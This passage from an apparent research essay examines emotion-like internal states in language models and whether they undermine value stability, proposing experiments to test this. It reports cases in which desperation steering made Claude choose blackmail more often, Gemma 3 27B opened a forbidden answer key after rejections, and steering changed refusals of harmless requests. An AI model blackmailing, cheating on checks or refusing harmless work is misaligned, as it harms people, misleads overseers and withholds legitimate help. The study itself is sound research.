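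Although a language model runs the same steps each time, what it attends to depends on its current activity, so a pattern for fear could in principle narrow its attention to threats. Models can also vary how much reasoning they write before they answer. Jhaveri and colleagues describe an experiment by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov in which steering a model along a single direction changed its confidence, its tendency to backtrack and its refusals of harmless requests together. This is closer to what Goldenberg and Gross ask for, but it isn't evidence that such changes last.

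Their objection is strong on the question of whether Claude has emotions, but it matters less for value stability. Even if the pattern for desperation is only a concept that the model learned from novels and uses to predict what a desperate character would do, strengthening it still makes blackmail much more common. Anyone who wants to know whether the model will keep to its values therefore has to take that pattern into account.

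### A useful signal or an inherited disturbance?

On one reading of this evidence, emotion-like states matter to how language models behave and may even be useful. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that frustration signals to an agent that its method isn't working, and discouragement that its goal may be out of reach. Because an agent on a long task needs both signals, they want developers to keep such states within a safe range rather than train them away.

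On the other reading, the states are disturbances inherited from human text. Novels and forums are full of people who do terrible things in desperation, and a model trained to predict such text learns that desperation leads to them. A system with a sound goal structure would count its failed attempts, estimate its chances of success and act accordingly. An internal pattern that meant "desperate" would give it no reason to blackmail anyone. Zare concedes that steering experiments can't refute this reading, because a model could be using the concept only to predict text.

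Evidence about what triggers these states could help decide between the readings. If frustration tracks progress towards a goal, a model stuck on an impossible puzzle should show it whether or not anyone complains. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), by Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, describes models that became distressed when users repeatedly rejected their answers. When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue", distress stayed low even on impossible puzzles. This looks like the reaction a person might have to criticism, though a model that nobody corrects may not know that it is failing. Claude's desperation, by contrast, rose when its programs failed their tests, even though nobody criticised it.

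Jhaveri and colleagues ran similar experiments on Gemma 3 27B without steering it. They rejected the model's answers up to seven times and then gave it an opportunity to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key. Higher internal levels of frustration and desperation predicted misconduct. Starting from a 50% chance of misconduct, an increase of one standard deviation in either level was associated with a chance of about 57%.

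When they steered the model slightly towards desperation, however, misconduct fell by four percentage points, and steering it in a random direction had the same effect. Because the steering was small, they consider this only weak evidence that desperation does not cause the misconduct.

They also trained copies of the model in ways meant to reduce frustration, and checked whether the copies could still repair errors in a chain of reasoning. They scored frustration from 0 to 10 and measured how much rejection raised it:

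| Additional training | Change in the rise in frustration | Change in the rate of repairing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with calm commentary, plus practice at finding errors | −1.78 | +3.3 to +5.5 percentage points |
| Solutions with neutral commentary, plus the same practice | −1.20 | About the same |
| Solutions with calm commentary, no practice | −1.18 | −2.0 to −3.2 percentage points |
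| Training towards a joyful character | −2.11 | −5.2 percentage points |

A neutral tone worked about as well as a calm one, and with the right practice Gemma became less frustrated without getting worse at repairing errors. So it doesn't seem to need frustration to correct itself, which favours the view that frustration is a disturbance.

But a further result points the other way. Most of the copies misbehaved less in general, but the gap between their conduct after rejection and after neutral replies stayed about the same. Only two kinds of training clearly narrowed it: the joyful character, and a set of documents that presented failure in a better light. Both made the model worse at correcting errors, and the documents lowered its repair rate by 22.7 percentage points. Whatever drives the model to cheat after rejection may overlap with whatever helps it notice mistakes. Or these two kinds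 of training may have been clumsy, since Jhaveri and colleagues tried each only once.

### An experiment to separate the readings

Both readings allow that emotion-like states affect today's models. They differ over what would happen without them, and strengthening a state can't settle that. Researchers would have to take the states away and see what the model could no longer do. They could give a model long tasks, some of them impossible, with opportunities to cheat and messages urging it to abandon its values, and compare four versions of it:

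- The unchanged model.
- A model whose emotion patterns the researchers hold at a neutral level throughout.
- A model in which they hold unrelated patterns fixed to the same degree, to check that interference alone isn't responsible for the results.
- A model with neutral emotion patterns that also stops at fixed intervals to review a plain record of its failures, its remaining time and the rules it has to keep.

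They would measure how often each version cheated, missed errors, persisted with hopeless methods and gave up its values. If the emotion patterns only disturb the model, the version without them should cheat less and do everything else just as well. If the patterns help the model regulate itself, that version should miss more errors or persist for too long. It might also give up its values more often, since Claude became more likely to choose blackmail when the researchers weakened its nervousness. The version with the plain record would then test whether regulation requires anything like emotion. If scheduled reviews restored its performance, the model needed regulation but not affect-like regulation.

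A bad result for the neutral model would still be ambiguous, because the model learned with the patterns in place and might fail without them even if another model could have learned to do without them from the start. Researchers could instead train a new system on material with almost no human emotion in it, such as code, mathematical proofs and games, and then on long tasks with enforced limits, as in Zare's grounding test. They would then look for internal signals that grow with failure, change the system's priorities and interrupt its plans. If such signals appeared, human text could not be their only source, and limited agents might tend to develop affect-like regulation whatever they learn from. If no such signals appeared and the system kept its values under pressure, it would be an example of a learned system that does without them.

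Neither comparison would show whether a sound goal structure protects a model from these states. To test this, researchers could apply the same amount of desperation to copies of a model whose values were trained differently, including copies trained on the ethical advice that worked well in *Teaching Claude Why*. Suppose desperation raised misconduct from 20% to 70% in a copy that had learned only to imitate good behaviour, but from 20% to 25% in a copy that had also learned the reasons for it. Both copies would have the same emotion patterns, so the difference in their values would explain why desperation affected the second copy's behaviour less.
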